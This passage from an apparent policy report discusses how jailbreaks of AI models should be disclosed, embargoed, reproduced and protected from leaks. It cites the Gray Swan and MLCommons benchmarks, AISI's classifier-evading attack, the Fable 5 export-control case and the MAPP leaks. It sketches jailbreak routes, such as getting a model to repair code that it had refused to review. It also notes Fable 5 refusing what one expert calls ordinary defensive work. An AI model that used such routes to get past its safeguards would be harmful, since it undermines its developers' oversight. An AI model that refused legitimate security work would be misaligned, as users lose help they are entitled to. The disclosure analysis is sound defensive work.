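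Under CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), the managers of a sharing group can pass AMBER material to members if the sender addressed it to the group, but they need the sender's permission to pass on AMBER+STRICT material. If the Frontier Model Forum follows the same rule, a finder who sends it a jailbreak can use the label to decide whether every member sees it. CISA also advises people to treat anything said aloud without a label as TLP:CLEAR, so a finder should state the label before describing an attack on a call.

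The labels are not legally binding, and they don't cover storage, encryption or licensing. They also don't stop a developer from training on what it receives. Senders can add restrictions that recipients must follow, but only a contract gives senders a legal remedy if a recipient ignores those restrictions.

### A release in tiers

The organisers of the later Gray Swan competition set different terms for sharing parts of one collection. Entrants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by taking up to nine successes for each combination of model and scenario. The public got only the testing software, the 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, and the option of asking Gray Swan to run the full benchmark. Partner laboratories got the data on their own models and on open-weight ones, and AISI and CAISI got everything.

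The paper also ranks 27 attack strategies by success rate. It describes the five most widely effective templates only in general terms, to prevent misuse.

The rule for choosing the 95 was easy to apply and protected users of closed models fairly well. However, the organisers ran each attack only once per model, and they note that an attack often fails when repeated on the model it first beat. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of ten closed models, for example, would fail on all ten in a single round 60% of the time, and the organisers would then class it as safe to publish. With five tries on each model, that falls to 8%. A finder with more dangerous attacks should repeat the test before relying on this rule. The rule also doesn't protect people who use Qwen, since all 95 attacks worked on it.

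The laboratories' tier kept each company from receiving a collection of working attacks on its rivals' products. But the paper doesn't specify whether the data on a laboratory's models includes attacks that first succeeded against a competitor's models and later also worked on the laboratory's own. If those attacks are left out, the two government institutes are the only recipients that can spot the overlap and warn the developers.

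### How AISI disclosed an attack of its own

Xander Davies of UK AISI is an author of both the competition paper and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the institute's post about an automated attack it developed. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5.

AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both companies reproduced it with AISI's help and built defences against it. The paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, came out in February 2026. AISI withheld the working prompts, the code and significant details of the method.

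AISI also checked whether the withholding worked. Experienced research engineers tried to build the attack from the public paper, and after watching them, AISI concluded that this would take substantial further research. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. A cautious finder should make the same check before publishing, though the result won't hold indefinitely. AI agents like Fang and colleagues' can also rebuild attacks, so a finder should test a draft with them as well as with people.

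The six weeks are close to CERT/CC's 45 days, but AISI did not wait for a complete fix. It argued that one was unlikely, because the attack exploits a general property of classifiers, and that skilled attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas. It also advised defenders to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. AISI had run the attack on accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many blocked requests. These are good reasons to publish an explanation, but would be much weaker reasons to publish the code.

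The paper mentions advance notice only to the companies whose systems AISI had tested. Other developers with similar classifiers may have learned of the problem from the paper, so a notice clause should cover such developers too.

### A sample timetable

This illustrative timetable uses the three-month hacking jailbreak from the earlier severity example.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finder sends the developer a description and redacted outputs under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, with draft terms and a publication date of day 45. |
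| 3 | The developer signs and gets the prompts. If nobody has replied, the finder takes the report to CERT/CC or a government institute. |
| 7 | The developer confirms the attack. The finder, having tried it on other companies' models, tells those affected and a government institute. |
| 21 | The developer installs a fix. The finder and an independent evaluator attack it with reworded versions. |
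| 30 | The developer improves the fix if any of those versions worked, and the testers try again. |
| 38 | The finder sends a draft explanation to everyone who had notice, and tests whether engineers or AI agents can rebuild the attack from it. |
| 45 | The finder publishes the explanation, with success rates before and after the fix. |
| 90 | The finder and the evaluator decide whether to release the prompts or set another date for review. |

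Signing by day 3 is realistic only if the developer has standard terms ready. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of the 264 companies they studied offered no channel for disclosure at all. If a developer has no channel, the 45 days should start when the finder reports to CERT/CC or an institute.

### If the deadline passes without a fix

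When the deadline arrives, the finder should be free to reveal that the flaw exists, but the prompts should stay private. How much else to publish depends on what the developer has done.

A developer that is making progress should get one extension, to day 90 at the latest. In return, it should explain the delay in writing and reduce the risk in the meantime, for example by limiting the affected abilities to verified customers. The finder should decide whether the explanation is good enough, with advice from the institute that received notice.

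If the developer has done nothing, the finder should publish a warning on day 45 so that businesses that use the model can restrict what they let it do. The warning should include the model's name, the type of harm, the success rate, the date of the first report and any reply from the developer, but not the attack method. The finder should also give the prompts to a government institute or a second evaluator, so that the developer can't dismiss the claim as unproven.

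A warning without a method puts less pressure on a developer than CERT/CC's deadline puts on a software vendor, because it doesn't help attackers much, and the developer might ignore it. Releasing the prompts would be harder to ignore, but it would harm people whose computers were attacked with the jailbroken model's help, and they have no control over the developer. A regulator with the power to demand a fix would be a better source of pressure.

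When no complete fix is possible, as AISI concluded about its own attack, the finder can do as AISI did and publish an explanation once developers have had time to build partial defences. For an open-weight model, the prompts will not become safe to release over time, so the finder should review them periodically and not promise to release them.

Some events should end the embargo early. If the attack leaks or someone else publishes it, whoever notices should tell all the other parties within a day, and the finder should be free to publish the explanation immediately. Evidence of misuse calls for the same notice, and for a public warning if that would help people protect themselves. If someone else discovers the attack but keeps it private, that is less serious, but it suggests that misusers may soon find it too, so the parties could move publication up to one week after they learn of the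 rediscovery. They could also publish early if every affected developer has a fix that has withstood reworded attacks.

If part of an attack tool becomes public early, recipients should still keep the rest secret. For example, if a blogger posts a general description, recipients can discuss that description but not the prompts. Once the prompts are public, the duty to keep them secret should end. Otherwise, a recipient could breach the contract by discussing something that anyone can find with a search engine.

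## Reproducing results that rest on undisclosed attacks

A finder who publishes success rates but keeps the prompts private asks readers to accept numbers they can't easily check. How much others can check depends on the kind of reproduction they attempt.

### Three kinds of reproduction

- A re-run repeats the same attack on the same system, with the same judge and number of tries.
- A rebuild recreates the attack from a written description, without the original prompts or code.
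- A fresh attack tests the same conclusion by different means. If one team concludes that a safeguard fails on hacking requests, another team tries to break it with an attack of its own.

| | Who can do it when the attack is private | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Recipients of the attack, while the original system still exists | The reported result was probably real | The result was wrong, the system has changed, or chance explains the difference |
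| Rebuild | People with a detailed description | The method works as described | The description may have left something out |
| Fresh attack | Anyone who can use the model | The safeguard is weak, whatever the truth about the original attack | Very little, because the original attack may be stronger |

Rebuilt attacks can come close to the original success rates. Fang and colleagues tested their 30 rebuilt attacks under the original papers' settings, and the success rates differed from the published ones by only 0.26 percentage points on average. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high, with a typical gap of 5.7 points, but these differences largely cancelled out in the average. The procedure also favoured agreement, because the system tried once more to improve any attack that fell more than 10 points short of the published rate. It made no similar correction when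 an attack exceeded the published rate.

Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks they implemented for the MLCommons benchmark. They point out that some studies count any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, while others require an answer that fully meets the harmful request. Differences between the models tested also contribute to the mismatch. Failing to reproduce an attack's success rate is therefore weak evidence that the original result was false.

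When an attack is shared only privately, the public largely cannot rebuild it, and AISI deliberately made rebuilding difficult when it described its own attack. Anyone can still test a safeguard with a new attack, but this can only confirm that the safeguard is weak. A failed attack does not show that it is strong, because a stronger attack may always exist.

### When the first evaluator chooses the second

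Suppose a laboratory reports an attack success rate of 40%, gives its attack set to a second laboratory of its choice, and the second gets 39%. The similar results make a clerical error or an invented result unlikely. But if both laboratories used a judge that counts harmless answers as successes, both figures are too high.

The first laboratory may choose a friend to reproduce its result, or a group that hopes to receive more attacks later. It could also ask three groups and mention only the one that confirmed the result. A second evaluator chosen this way is only partly independent, even if its staff are honest. It would be more independent if someone else chose it, if it scored the answers with its own judge, and if it promised in advance to publish whatever it found.

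### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, is the clearest current example of a public result that depends on private attacks. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, tested eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones.

The test used 264 seed prompts (harmful requests in plain words), 24 for each of 11 subjects such as violent crime and privacy. Each model answered the plain requests and then versions disguised by jailbreaks. MLCommons built twelve attacks but excluded one from the results because of a limitation in its automated judge. With the other eleven, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

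The increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models. Three of the larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to interpret disguised answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right.

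| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Names, sizes and the rule for choosing them | |
| Requests | The selection method and the public pool of about 12,000 prompts it drew on | Which attacks went with which requests |
| Attacks | Broad categories and the average result for each | The specific attacks, the disguised prompts and the code |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and its decision thresholds |
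| Results | An overall grade and increase for each model; totals by subject and by attack category | Each model's results by subject or attack category |

Approved auditors and researchers may inspect the withheld material, the models' answers and the human labels. The only outside review reported so far is the member organisation's, which covered the attack code. Reading the code may reveal bugs, but even a fully independent reviewer would have to run the attacks to confirm the success rates.

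MLCommons withholds the detailed results for each model because it doesn't yet consider them accurate enough. A member organisation suggested publishing such sensitive figures only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. It can't calculate proper margins yet because the judge returns only a yes or no and makes too many mistakes.

### What a reader can check

A reader can check the published arithmetic. If each of the eight models answered all 24 requests on a subject once, each baseline rate is based on 192 answers. The 1.56% rate for violent crime would then correspond to three unsafe answers. Across all 11 subjects, the published rates would correspond to 234 unsafe answers out of 2,112, or 11.08%, as reported.

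The judge's error rates don't fit the results so well. MLCommons reports that the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If u is the true share of unsafe answers, the share that the judge flags should be

0.836u + 0.379(1 − u) = 0.379 + 0.457u.

This can't be less than 37.9%, whatever u is, yet the judge flagged only 18.65% of answers under attack. The stated error rates therefore can't apply to the whole benchmark run. They come from a separate set of 859 human-labelled answers, which may have contained fewer of the plain refusals that are easy to score. One person labelled most of that set, although nine reviewers had agreed well on an initial 40 answers. A reader can see a problem but would need the labels and the judge to find its cause.

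MLCommons found another mistake that readers could hardly have found themselves. It had meant to exclude any model that helped write attacks from the test, but it discovered after the run that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also one of the models being tested. It disclosed the overlap and estimated its largest possible effect. As a hypothetical example, if Qwen's unsafe rate over all eleven attacks was 40% and the affected attack always succeeded, removing that attack would lower the rate to 34%. MLCommons says the model's grade would not change. MLCommons deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, but outsiders have to trust that it found any others of this kind.

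Because all eight models are open-weight, anyone can test the benchmark's main conclusions with their own attacks. MLCommons tested the models through a hosting company, which served a compressed version of Qwen, so downloaded copies may not behave exactly the same. But if other teams also found that small models weaken much more under attack than large ones, readers would have good reason to believe it without seeing MLCommons' prompts.

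In the previous version of the benchmark, the average increase was 19.8 points, close to the 21 for the small models in the new version. This is only weak support, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 an unpublished jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

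Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

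That evening the government sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

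In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order and defended its model against it, but the government had not confirmed that this was the right report.

#### What the report showed

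Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty expert, read the report after Anthropic sent it to her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it, which requires finding the flaws. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work that every capable model should be able to do.

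People familiar with Amazon's concerns told reporters that the main worry was the model's ability to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only that the model had identified minor, known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code to exploit a flaw. These accounts are compatible, but they give quite different impressions of the danger, and readers without the report can't tell which is fairest.

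#### Who checked it

Anthropic reports that when it tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that all eight models it tested on the exploit could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the company doesn't give the number of tries or the success rates, and it had an obvious interest in this result.

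Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter against the controls. Moussouris writes that the colleagues who signed had not read the report, so their signatures don't amount to a check of it. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that the letter argued other models could do similar work.

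Moussouris's review is the best outside evidence about what the report contained. She is well qualified, and she said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic passage quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report. She also describes reading the tests, not running them. An administration official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on her technical argument, but a reviewer both sides had chosen would have been harder to dismiss.

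CAISI was better placed to provide an independent check. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published this verdict. Anthropic also reports that the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Resilient Cyber claims that CAISI confirmed this figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't attribute it to CAISI.

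Press coverage can make such claims look better supported than they are. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports the tests on other models and the 99% figure, but lists Anthropic's post as its only source.

On 26 June, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested. Outsiders knew roughly how the technique worked by then, but they couldn't try it on the original system because the model was offline. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, so outsiders still couldn't test the technique against the original safeguards. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The draft severity scale that followed would help people discuss such a case, but they would still need a reliable result to score.

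### A protocol for re-running private attacks

An evaluator can keep its attacks private and still let a second body check the results:

1. The developer freezes a copy of the model, its safeguards and its settings, and keeps that copy until the checks are over. It can patch the public version in the meantime.
2. Before testing, the first evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of the attack set. It does the same for the request list, the judge, the number of tries and the method for calculating the result, so that it can't change them later to get a better number.
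3. It logs every attempt, including failures, with the time, prompt, answer, model version and verdict. When testing ends, it publishes a hash of the log.
4. A second body, which the first evaluator did not choose alone, draws a random sample of the logged attempts and re-runs them on the frozen copy.
5. Both publish their results by an agreed date, including any disagreements they haven't resolved.

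MLCommons could adopt most of this fairly easily because it already keeps the prompts, answers, settings and scoring records. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions as one way to support reproduction.

#### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If an evaluator publishes the hash of an attack set in June and shows the set to an auditor in October, the auditor can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to check whether the set has changed.

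| Question | Does a matching hash answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did this attack set exist when the evaluator published the hash? | Yes, if the publication date is reliable |
| Has anyone changed it since? | Yes |
| Did the evaluator use this set in the test? | No |
| Do the attacks work? | No |
| Was this the evaluator's only attack set? | No |

The last question matters because an evaluator could publish hashes of ten attack sets, test them all, and report only the one that produced the result it wanted. A public register would help if evaluators had to account for every hash they entered.

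The second body would need every attack to check a hash of the whole set. If the evaluator instead publishes a separate hash for each attack, the second body needs only the attacks in its sample. But then a developer could hash every prompt in its logs and look for matches to find out which prompts belonged to the test. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long secret random string rᵢ to each attack aᵢ and publishes H(rᵢ, aᵢ), where H is the hash function. It then gives the second body the random strings for the sampled attacks only.

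An adaptive attack's prompts don't exist until the test begins, so the evaluator can't hash them in advance. It can instead hash the attack code and settings beforehand and log the prompts as the code produces them. But the hash doesn't prove that the code produced the logged prompts, so the second body should also run the code, on the evaluator's machines if the code is too dangerous to hand over.

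#### What a random sample can show

The second body should draw the sample after the first evaluator publishes its log's hash, using a number that neither could have predicted, such as a later lottery result. Otherwise the first evaluator could alter the records of the attempts it expected the second body to check.

The sample doesn't have to be large to catch careless scoring. If 5% of the verdicts in the log are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them, even if the log contains thousands of attempts. The second body can find wrong verdicts by reading the stored answers.

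New answers are harder to compare, because the same prompt may succeed on one try and fail on the next. The second body should therefore compare success rates rather than individual attempts. In this example, the first evaluator reports 40% from 1,000 attempts and the second gets 28% from 100. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50, so the two need to look for a cause. They could start by scoring the second body's answers with the first evaluator's judge. If the rate rises to 37%, most of the gap comes from differences between the judges. If it stays at 28%, the frozen copy may not match the original system, or the log may be faulty.

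Sampling also limits what a leak would expose, since the second body holds 100 prompts instead of 1,000. This protection is weaker if all the prompts use the same template, because a few examples would reveal the template.

The protocol can't show that the frozen copy matches what the public uses. A developer could submit a version with stronger safeguards, so the second body should also try a few of the less sensitive attacks through an ordinary account.

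In the Fable 5 case, Amazon could have given CAISI the code samples and requests on 11 June. CAISI could then have re-run some of them on Fable 5 and on weaker models, and reported the results to both sides in writing. If officials feared immediate harm, they could have suspended access first and used the results to decide how long to keep it suspended. Anthropic has since promised to give the government new safeguards to test independently, which would make such a check easier.

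### Does science need open materials?

The objection to restricting access is that science depends on letting anyone look for mistakes, including people no custodian would think to invite. If MLCommons had published its attack code, for example, an outsider might have noticed the Qwen overlap before the test, instead of MLCommons noticing it afterwards. Approved reviewers may also share the assumptions of the people who approved them, and a strong critic may never get access.

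Other fields accept results based on data that researchers cannot publish. Medical researchers use patients' records, and economists use confidential tax and census files. Statistical agencies typically let approved researchers analyse such files in a secure facility, and agency staff check the output before it leaves. Other teams can apply for the same data and repeat the analysis.

These arrangements have advantages that private attack sets lack. A statistical agency usually has no stake in whether an economist's conclusion is right, while MLCommons holds the evidence for its own benchmark. Researchers with confidential data can often publish their analysis code, so anyone can check it for errors without the data, but with a jailbreak the code may be the most dangerous part.

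The comparison therefore supports keeping attacks private only where outsiders can realistically get access. A custodian should publish its criteria for admission, decide within a fixed time and give reasons for refusals, as IBBIS does. It should also report how many people applied and how many tried to reproduce the results.

Openness matters more for some claims than for others. If a laboratory claims to have broken a safeguard, an independent body can verify this with a few re-runs, and the public loses little by not seeing the prompts. A claim that a model is safe, or safer than a competitor, depends on the whole attack set being strong and fair, which a re-run can't show. Independent experts would have to examine the set, and other teams would have to try new attacks. Until they have, buyers and regulators shouldn't treat a good score from a private test as proof of safety.

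## Preventing and detecting leaks

Anyone who checks a private attack needs a copy of it, or at least access to it, and could leak it. Attacks can leak in several ways, and a precaution that prevents one kind of leak may not prevent another.

- Breach of terms: a recipient passes on material it had agreed to keep, for money, as a favour or by mistake.
- Theft: an outsider breaks into a recipient's computers, or someone who works there takes a copy.
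- Legal compulsion: a government orders the recipient to hand the attack over despite the NDA.
- Reconstruction: outsiders work out the attack from its fix, as one did with the Linux repair. Nobody in the circle has disclosed anything, so this isn't strictly a leak. It can look like one, though, and an investigator should rule it out before accusing a recipient.

### The record of Microsoft's early warnings

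MAPP, Microsoft's early-warning programme for security companies, has had one proven leak and two suspected ones.

The proven leak concerned Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Microsoft patched a flaw in it on 13 March 2012 and learned two days later of public code that used the flaw to crash computers. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) said in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match what partners had received. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Luigi Auriemma, who found the flaw, recognised in the code a data packet he had written. Someone who had found the flaw independently would have written a different packet, so the code almost certainly came from his report.

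Auriemma had sent the report to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, so the leak could have come from ZDI, Microsoft or a partner. ZDI said it was "100% confident" that it wasn't the source, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. In May Microsoft announced that it had expelled Hangzhou DPTech for breaching its NDA. Microsoft didn't explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what the company had done.

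The later cases involved Exchange, Microsoft's email server, and SharePoint, its software for sharing documents.

| | Exchange, 2021 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers reveal the flaw to the vendor | 5 January | May, at a hacking contest |
| Microsoft notifies partners | 23 February, with demonstration code | 24 June, 3 July and 7 July |
| First known attacks | 6 January | 7 July |
| Patch | 2 March | 8 July, but incomplete; final fixes on 21 July |
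| Partner publicly found responsible | None | None |

#### Exchange

A leak from MAPP can't explain the first attacks on Exchange. According to the timeline in BornCity's *Was there a leak at Microsoft in the Exchange mass hack?*, those attacks began almost seven weeks before partners heard of the flaws. A leak is a more plausible explanation for the second wave. It began around 28 February, five days after partners received the demonstration code, and some of the attackers' tools resembled that code, according to Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*.

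Gizmodo's *Microsoft investigates whether leaked proof of concept* reports that MAPP had about 80 members, around ten of them in China, and that only some members got the code. Microsoft said it had seen no sign of a leak from inside the company. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese partners. But a resemblance between tools is much weaker evidence of a leak than Auriemma's packet, because the January attackers already had working exploits and could have passed them on.

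#### SharePoint

Dustin Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness, gave the SharePoint notification dates reported in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. He thinks the most likely explanation is that someone in MAPP used the information to build the exploits. Microsoft's analysis in *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) "suggests" that the first attempts came as early as 7 July. Microsoft names two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. The attacks breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

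Childs's case rests mainly on timing. The first notice went out 13 days before the first known attempts, which left plenty of time to build an exploit. But his dates don't show which partners received which notice. ZDI also runs Pwn2Own, the contest where a researcher demonstrated the flaw in May, so it had the details itself and has some interest in tracing the leak to someone else.

Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable offered another explanation, quoted from The Register in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* A researcher had used Google's Gemini to help reproduce the exploit, and the attackers might have done something similar. Many of the later attacks could have used an exploit reconstructed from the patch, since SentinelOne's *SharePoint ToolShell* reports that demonstration code surfaced by 14 July, six days after the first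 patch. Reconstruction can't explain the attempts on 7 July, the day before the patch, which could have come from a leak or an independent discovery.

A Microsoft spokesperson said there were "multiple working theories on the cause" and didn't comment on what the company's investigation had found. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants more US firms to exclude Chinese companies, treats Microsoft's later restrictions as apparent confirmation that Beijing was passing MAPP information to its hackers. That goes too far, because Microsoft could sensibly restrict a risky channel without knowing whether it had leaked.

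#### The limit on demonstration code

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. A company spokesperson said these partners would instead get a general written description when the patch came out. Chinese partners had previously received information at least 24 hours before the patch, according to Claims Journal.

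The main concern was China, where a 2021 law requires companies and researchers to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of identifying them. A partner told about a flaw 24 hours before the patch could wait for its release and still meet that deadline, but a partner told five days before could not. It's unclear whether this law covers flaws that a company learns about from Microsoft instead of identifying itself. But China's 2017 intelligence law is broader and requires companies to support and cooperate with the intelligence services.

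Companies may also have commercial reasons to hand over attacks. Experts told The Wire China (*Microsoft’s Hacking Headache*, 2025) that Chinese security companies are more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking. A finder who checks only whether the law would force a recipient to hand over an attack could miss a recipient that would do so willingly.

### Thefts from capable owners

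Even owners with excellent security have lost their attack tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the way Windows shares files. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, but many computers still lacked the patch on 12 May, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world. The public still doesn't know for certain who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

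FireEye, an American security company, handled a theft much better than the NSA did. In December 2020 it announced that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools its red team used to test clients' defences. It immediately published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly signatures that let security products recognise the tools, and listed the flaws that defenders should patch first. It did this even though it had seen no sign that anyone was using the stolen tools. However, its problem was easier than the NSA's, because none of its tools relied on a previously unknown flaw.

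AI developers are attractive targets too. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describes how researchers from a company called Hacktron, looking for a bounty, got into OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026:

1. They found a bug in Discourse, the outside service that hosts OpenAI's community forum.
2. With Claude's help they turned the bug into an exploit and got into the forum's server.
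3. There they found tokens, strings that keep users logged in, and discovered that these also worked on ChatGPT.
4. Some tokens belonged to OpenAI staff, and through one of those accounts the researchers could read files in a private store of OpenAI's software.

The researchers stopped at that point, and OpenAI closed the route. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that the work took less than three days and one of the researchers thought it would have taken him two to three months without Claude. Some of the staff accounts were connected to internal email. Neither report says that Hacktron could reach the jailbreaks people submit to OpenAI's bounties, but a company that receives jailbreak submissions could easily have some in its staff's inboxes.

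### The Mythos leak

The clearest leak from a restricted AI programme involved access to a model rather than a set of attacks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, access was limited to 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations. Members of a private Discord channel were using the model on the day it was announced.

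According to press reports based on Bloomberg's reporting, someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors helped a group get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. It had learned those names from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no breach beyond the contractor's environment.

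*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He is right about the general danger, but this leak apparently came through a contractor, not one of those companies. A finder who counts only the approved recipients will underestimate the risk, because each recipient also has suppliers.

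Anthropic still controlled the model and could cut off the group's access. A finder who has handed over a file of prompts can't get it back, which is a good reason to run tests on recipients' behalf where possible instead of sending them the prompts.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

If each of n recipients has a chance p of leaking an attack in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks it that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The figures below are illustrative and assume that p is 1%.

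| Recipients | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% |
| 80 | 55% | 98% |

Nobody has measured p for jailbreaks, but MAPP allows a rough estimate for software flaws. If it has had about 80 partners throughout the 18 years since 2008, the total is 1,440 partner-years. One proven leak gives a rate of 0.07% per partner per year, and counting the suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025 raises it to 0.2%. Both rates are well below 1%, but they exclude leaks that nobody noticed. MAPP's partners also risk losing business if Microsoft expels them, a deterrent that a lone researcher may not have.

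An average also hides the differences between recipients. Suppose 19 recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year and one careless recipient has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is 26%. Removing the careless recipient lowers it to 17%, and the finder would have to remove about ten of the others to get the same reduction.

The number of people with access at each recipient organisation matters just as much. If 20 organisations each let 100 people see the attack, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is again 18%. With five people at each organisation, it falls to 1%.

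#### Why leaks may not be independent

Several recipients may rely on the same supplier. In the extreme case, all 20 store the attack with one company, and it can leak only through a breach there. If the chance of a breach is 1% a year, so is the chance of a leak, compared with 18% if each recipient had an independent 1% risk. But cutting the list from 20 recipients to five would not lower that chance, and a supplier that holds secrets for 20 evaluators is more tempting to thieves than any one of them.

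Laws can also affect many recipients at once. MAPP had at least a dozen Chinese members in 2025. If the same law obliges all of them to pass on what they learn, the government can get the information from any one of them, so removing eleven would hardly reduce the risk. Microsoft's decision to limit what they all receive makes more sense than removing some of them would have.

One breach can also lead to another. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. That compromise eventually helped strangers find a restricted model at a different company. Mistakes can also spread through suppliers. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that one outside partner built all four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's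 models reached the open internet. Those were faulty tests, not leaks, but a partner that sets up one evaluator's storage badly may do the same for others.

Determined thieves also undermine the formula because they target the weakest recipient instead of picking one at random. One poorly protected laptop can therefore matter more than 19 well-guarded servers.

### Limiting what recipients hold

The simplest precaution is to give the attack to fewer people. This weakens testing most when it excludes skilled testers, so whoever found the attack should first limit how many people at each receiving organization can access it.

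The next precaution is to send a description instead of working code, as Microsoft now does with some partners. This protects against breach of terms, theft and legal compulsion, since nobody can sell, steal or demand code that the recipient doesn't have. However, the recipient gets a weaker test, and the protection declines as AI models get better at turning descriptions into working code. One researcher reproduced the SharePoint exploit with Gemini's help, and Fang and colleagues' agents rebuild jailbreaks from papers. A description should therefore leave out the details that such agents need, even if this makes it less useful to recipients.

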